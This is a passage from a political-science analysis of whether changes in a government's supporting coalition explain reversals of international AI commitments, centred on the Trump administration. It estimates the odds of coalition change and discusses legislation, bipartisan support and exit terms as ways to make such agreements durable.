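Lobbying and coalition change are hard to separate because some of the investors joined the government. Trump put the venture capitalist David Sacks in charge of AI policy. He also made Jacob Helberg, a former adviser to the software company Palantir who had once donated to Democrats, under secretary of state for economic growth. In June 2026 Helberg launched an international Declaration on AI Opportunity and argued that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). So besides dropping old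 promises that did not suit these supporters, the administration was making new ones that did.

However, the industry tries to influence whoever is in power. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group that backs candidates from both parties, so a Democratic president would have faced similar pressure. Companies also want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for cooperation with China on safety, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports, and had kept working with the government's testing center. Industry influence may therefore help explain both why model testing survived and why other promises did not.

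Competition with China, a popular explanation, is consistent with almost any outcome. Trump argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States, while Berkowitz treats the September agreement as an acknowledgment that the two countries are serious competitors. Biden was also competing with China when he restricted its access to advanced chips in 2022, yet he then made all eight of the promises that Trump inherited. DeepSeek's success came too late to explain a reversal that the Republican platform had already promised, though it may have strengthened the case for moving quickly.

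Advances in AI explain the events of 2026 better than those of 2025. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive said his company was also easing its pace, and public concern about catastrophic risks was growing. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents with China. Such dangers would give any president a reason to want a channel to China. But the slowdowns cannot have started the process, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. In early 2025, every government could see roughly the same technical progress, yet no other government retreated as far as the United States.

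Weak legal form also cannot explain why the United States differed from its partners. The Bletchley Declaration's lack of legal force made retreat equally easy for every country that agreed to it, but other governments still backed the second safety report when the United States declined.

A wish to undo Biden's work fits Trump's first day in office better than his later record. Trump could have withdrawn Biden's signature from the Council of Europe convention by letter and disowned the statement on nuclear weapons in one sentence, but he did neither. His administration renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept much of its work, which suggests a milder form of the same motive.

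Trump's own views are the hardest rival explanation to test, because he and his coalition came to power together. Comparing his two terms helps only partly. In 2020 Kratsios, who was already working for Trump, defended joining the Global Partnership on AI as a way to counter China. By 2026 he rejected global governance of AI altogether. The president, party and adviser were the same, so their views had probably changed along with the technology. But technology investors had joined the coalition in between, which could also explain the difference, so the coalition argument remains possible but unproven.

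### What one transition can and cannot confirm

Coalition change explains the revocation of Biden's order well, because the party had promised it in advance and an organized group of supporters wanted it. It also explains reasonably well the refusal in Paris and the new promises the administration has made since. It is less useful for the eight inherited promises, where the amount of work each required is a better predictor of which survived. Coalition change explains neither the suspension of the British deal nor the opening to China.

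The most informative comparison would be with a United States in which Kamala Harris had won in 2024. The leader would have changed but the supporting coalition would not, and the country, the technology and the rivalry with China would have been the same. That outcome can't be observed, but Harris, who had represented the United States at Bletchley, would probably have kept more of Biden's promises, though she might have scaled some back too.

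The six governments are too few to make up for the missing comparison. Four had a coalition change and two did not, and only the United States had a clear reversal. If coalition changes had no effect and the one reversal occurred at random, there would still be a two-in-three chance that it would occur in one of the four governments with a coalition change. Even if all four had reversals and the other two had none, that pattern would arise by chance one time in fifteen, which is too often to be statistically significant.

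A dramatic reversal in one democracy is also compatible with coalition changes having no average effect. Suppose that new democratic leaders reverse their country's AI promises 10 percent of the time, regardless of who supports them. Among four coalition changes, the chance of at least one reversal would then be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. People also ask about the United States largely because it reversed course, and a case that attracts attention for that reason will tend to support any theory of reversals.

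Even if coalition change explained the entire American record, that record could not confirm the central finding, because the finding is clearest for nondemocracies and mostly weak or absent for democracies like these six. China is the most important nondemocracy to have made promises about AI, but Xi has led it since 2012, so no change of leader has yet tested those promises.

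## What the finding predicts for coming changes of government

A government that signs a ten-year agreement on AI in December 2026 cannot know who will lead its partner in 2036, but past rates of coalition change give a starting estimate. In the CHISOLS figures for 1946 to 2008, 12.7 percent of democratic country-years and 4.7 percent of nondemocratic ones had a coalition change. If every year carries the same risk *p*, whatever happened in the years before, the chance of at least one coalition change in *n* years is

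1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of at least one change in the leader's supporting coalition over ten years is 1 − 0.873¹⁰, or about 74 percent, for a democracy and 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38 percent, for a nondemocracy.

| Chance of at least one coalition change in | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nondemocracy | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| One democracy | 33% | 49% | 74% |
| A democracy or its nondemocratic partner | 42% | 60% | 84% |
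| Either of two democracies | 56% | 74% | 93% |

The last two rows also assume that the two countries' changes are unrelated, although a world recession can bring down several governments at once. All the figures assume that rates from 1946 to 2008 still hold.

Treating the years as independent is wrong for countries that vote on a fixed schedule. A change of party in the White House normally comes only in the January after a presidential election. Eleven of the twenty elections from 1948 to 2024, or 55 percent, produced one. An American agreement signed now will span two inaugurations in its first ten years, so the chance of a coalition change in that time is 1 − 0.45², or about 80 percent. An agreement signed in December 2028 would span three, and the chance would be 91 percent.

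Democracies also differ in how often their leaders' supporting coalitions change. Suppose half of them have a change in 5.4 percent of years and the other half in 20 percent. The average is still 12.7 percent, but the chance of at least one change in ten years is 43 percent in the first half and 89 percent in the second. Those average 66 percent, compared with 74 percent if every democracy had the 12.7 percent rate. A partner should therefore look first at the country's own history.

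None of these figures is the chance that a government will break an agreement. Suppose a democracy has a 1.5 percent chance of breaking an agreement in a year without a coalition change and, contrary to most of the evidence on democracies, a 3 percent chance in a year with one. Its chance of breaking the agreement within ten years would be 15.7 percent, compared with 14.0 percent if coalition changes had no effect. The difference is small because only about one year in eight has a coalition change. It would be larger if the added risk lasted for the new leader's whole term. The evidence that coalition changes lead to broken alliances is much clearer for nondemocracies.

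### The calendar

| Country | Next important date | Is a new leader certain? | What would count as a coalition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Presidential election, spring 2027 | Yes | A president from outside Emmanuel Macron's party |
| China | Communist Party congress, autumn 2027 | No | Nothing, while the party rules |
| United States | Inauguration, January 20, 2029 | Yes | A president who is not a Republican |
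| Britain | General election, by August 2029 | No | A prime minister who is not from Labour |

Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term, and the party rule would count very different successors equally as coalition changes. Édouard Philippe, his former prime minister, would count because he leads a small party of his own, although he would share many of Macron's voters. A president from the far-right National Rally would also count, but the change in supporters would be much larger. Either successor could end France's political commitments on AI without anyone else's approval, though not repeal the EU's AI Act alone. The National Rally has long wanted to take powers back from the EU.

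In Britain, the Conservatives founded the AI institute and Labour kept it, so little should change if the Conservatives return to power. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, is harder to predict because it has never governed. In 2025 it promised to repeal the online safety law that American trade negotiators dislike. A Reform government might therefore help the stalled technology deal with Washington, even if it weakened Britain's other promises.

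The theory predicts continuity in China after Xi Jinping, but only because the coding rules do not count struggles between factions. Under these rules, all of the measured risk that a coalition change poses to a US–China agreement comes from the American side.

The Constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so the 2028 election will have no sitting president on the ballot. The governing party has won only one of the eight such elections since 1948, in 1988. Axios reported an Emerson College poll in which three Democrats, Pete Buttigieg, Gavin Newsom and Jon Ossoff, each led both Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio by a few points. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez trailed Vance 44 percent to 46 percent. Eight elections are a small sample and polls two years ahead are weak evidence, but a coalition change in January 2029 looks more likely than not.

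### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but this did not change the leader's supporting coalition. Trump is still president, and the same groups keep him in power. The elections increased executive constraint, because from January 2027 he will need his opponents' consent for more of his actions. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists the new majority's powers as investigations, spending negotiations, legislation and blocking the president's nominees.

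Congress can use those powers to protect some AI commitments much better than others. It can pay for the testing of models or refuse to confirm an official who wants to stop it, but it has no comparable way to protect a political commitment. Trump could still renounce the Bletchley Declaration, and Congress could not make him support the next international report on AI safety.

Democrats plan to legislate on AI. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and that other members want to question AI executives under oath. According to the article, any such law is unlikely to be enacted while Trump is president, since he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Democrats could attach AI provisions to the bills Congress must pass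 every year, which are harder for a president to veto.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) is more optimistic and expects a law in the first months of 2027 that makes testing mandatory for the most powerful models. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim's forecast therefore depends mostly on Trump agreeing to sign. He might sign after such a defeat, but in September he was calling the warnings about AI a hoax.

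### What possible presidents say

Vance's position has hardly changed since his speech in Paris. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes his view that excessive regulation could give China the advantage and entrench the biggest American companies. When the heads of AI companies asked for more oversight in September 2026, Vance said their request felt like a "Trojan horse".

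Among Democrats, Ossoff has come closest to proposing a new international commitment. At a rally that month, he said a capable president would "lead the world toward an AI treaty" (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Kamala Harris called for safeguards and for cooperation with China during a visit to Seoul in October (Shim 2026, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*). Newsom, the governor of California, has concentrated on his own state, where he signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight and "kill switches" that let developers shut their systems down.

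Democrats are less united on how far to go. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in AI development, many of the party's possible 2028 candidates avoided taking a position (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*).

Most of these statements concern rules for American companies, so they are weak evidence of how a candidate would treat promises to other governments. Voters' strongest feelings are also about a domestic issue, the building of data centers. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on the day of the midterms, in which 42 percent of registered voters called limits on new data centers very important or their most important issue. If supporters' interests drive policy, a Democrat would be more likely to break an international promise that required more data centers at home than a promise to share test results, which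 few voters will have heard of.

### Predictions that could fail

The long-run evidence predicts that most AI promises by the democracies in the calendar will survive, because coalition changes in democracies have had weak or no visible effects on most commitments. The prediction would look wrong if new coalitions in France, the United States and Britain abandoned or downgraded more than half of the AI promises they inherited. If leaders who kept their predecessors' supporters did the same, the cause would probably be something other than the change of coalition, such as the technology.

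Knowing a commitment's legal form and domestic support allows more specific predictions. The table covers the first two years after a coalition change in a democracy. For a change in the United States in January 2029, that period would end in January 2031.

| Commitment | Prediction | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, with support in both main parties | The new government keeps it and pays for it | The new government withdraws or breaks a major term |
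| Binding, with support in one party | The new government renegotiates it or leaves with proper notice | The new government stops complying while still bound |
| Political, with support in both main parties | The new government keeps it | The new government ends it or halves its staff or funding |
| Political, with support in one party, and costly to carry out | The new government downgrades or abandons it | The new government maintains its staff and funding |

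Comparing the second and third rows would show whether a commitment's legal form or its support from the parties matters more to how long it lasts. The record so far suggests that support matters more. That would be wrong if binding commitments that only one party supported outlasted political commitments that both supported.

The AI incident channel with China probably belongs in the third row, because it is a political commitment that Trump agreed to and Harris has called for the same kind of cooperation. The finding predicts that a Democratic president would keep it, and closing it while China was still using it would count against that prediction. The Declaration on AI Opportunity reflects the administration's dislike of restrictive rules, so it belongs in the fourth row if it gets a staff and a budget. If a Democratic administration then kept funding it as before, that would be evidence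 that supporters' interests matter less than the coalition argument implies.

A Vance presidency would be even more informative. Vance would have the same supporting coalition as his predecessor, so the coalition argument predicts that he would keep the channel with China. But his warning in Paris about working with authoritarian regimes suggests he might close it. If he did so without a Chinese breach or a shift among Republican supporters, his own beliefs would explain the decision better than his coalition would.

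A Chinese succession offers a similar test. If Xi's successor stayed in the channel, the result would fit the coding rules but would be weak evidence, because a leader gives up so little by staying. If the successor left soon after taking power, with no provocation from Washington, either supporters matter less than the theory implies or the rules had missed a change of faction. To decide which, researchers would need evidence about the successor's backers that was gathered without reference to the decision to leave.

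A single outcome would be only weak evidence for or against these predictions, because they describe what usually happens. Even a prediction that is right four times in five could fail in one or more of the first few cases.

### Legislation and money

Governments can control some of the risk in a transition. The American center that tests AI models has been vulnerable because no law established it. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. If such a law had existed in 2025, the commerce secretary could still have changed the center's priorities within the law's terms, but closing the center would have required an act of Congress.

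The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2032, a period that extends past the next presidential transition, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an attempt to remove a cap on its expert staff. Both episodes show a drawback of legislating early, since a figure set in 2026 may be far too small by 2029 and will need another vote to change.

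A law could also restore the information that American officials lost when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced that July with cosponsors from both parties, would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is domestic, but a government can hardly tell China about an AI incident that no company has reported to it. The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size, so a small company with an unexpectedly powerful model might escape the strictest ones. If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

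### Support from both parties

Support in both parties is probably the best protection, but winning it usually requires concessions. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan combined a legal basis for the testing center with a provision overriding many state AI laws. That provision would have lasted three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Democrat who likes California's rules may find three years without them a lot to give up for a permanent testing center.

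To win support from both parties, an agreement with another country often has to promise less. Myrick asks whether a less polarized Congress might have produced a nuclear agreement with Iran that both parties supported, and whether it would have lasted. Such an agreement might have lasted, but Iran would have had to accept it too, and the terms that won over Republicans could have driven Iran away. An AI agreement with China faces the same difficulty. Both American parties and Beijing could accept a duty only to report incidents, but all three might reject inspections of data centers.

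### Technical bodies with their own staff

Officials with technical skills can make themselves useful to governments of either party, as the American testing center did under Trump. This protects their institution only while the government in power finds its work useful. Officials who defended a program that voters had rejected would also pose a problem for democracy.

An international body with its own employees and several sources of money depends less on any one government. The International Atomic Energy Agency could keep inspecting nuclear sites if a large member left, although losing the United States would cost it about a quarter of its regular budget. The network of AI safety institutes has no comparable staff, and much of its work therefore depends on what each national institute can spare. A permanent body to test AI models would be expensive, though, and it would need access to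 models that companies and governments treat as secrets. Members might also take years to agree on its powers.

### Exit terms

A notice period can keep a commitment in force while a government that opposes it is in power. Under the Paris climate agreement, the United States had to wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal and another year before leaving. Trump's first withdrawal therefore took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election, and Joe Biden rejoined the agreement after 107 days. By 2025 the three-year wait had expired and only the one-year notice period still applied, so Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, with three years of his term left.

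Existing AI commitments have short notice periods. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but a party can leave about three months after giving notice. The nonbinding technology deal between the United States and Britain has a notice period of up to 180 days. Longer periods would give domestic supporters more time to object, but they could discourage countries from joining and would bind members to outdated rules. Many AI models would go out of use before a four-year notice period ended.

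Negotiators can reduce this loss of flexibility by putting the lasting duty in the main text and the technical details in an annex that is easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already under control without ratifying a new treaty. If members cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the change binds even those who voted against it. An AI agreement could update its list of dangerous capabilities in the same way. However, each government would be accepting in advance some rules it may later oppose, which could make the agreement harder to defend after a coalition change.

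Governments can also choose shorter agreements. By the averages above, a given democracy has a 33 percent chance of a coalition change during a three-year agreement, less than half the chance over ten years. Signing soon after an election can reduce the chance further. A three-year agreement signed with the United States in February 2029 would probably last its full term under one president, but it would expire in February 2032, as the next presidential primaries were beginning, when an agreement on AI might be hardest to renew.
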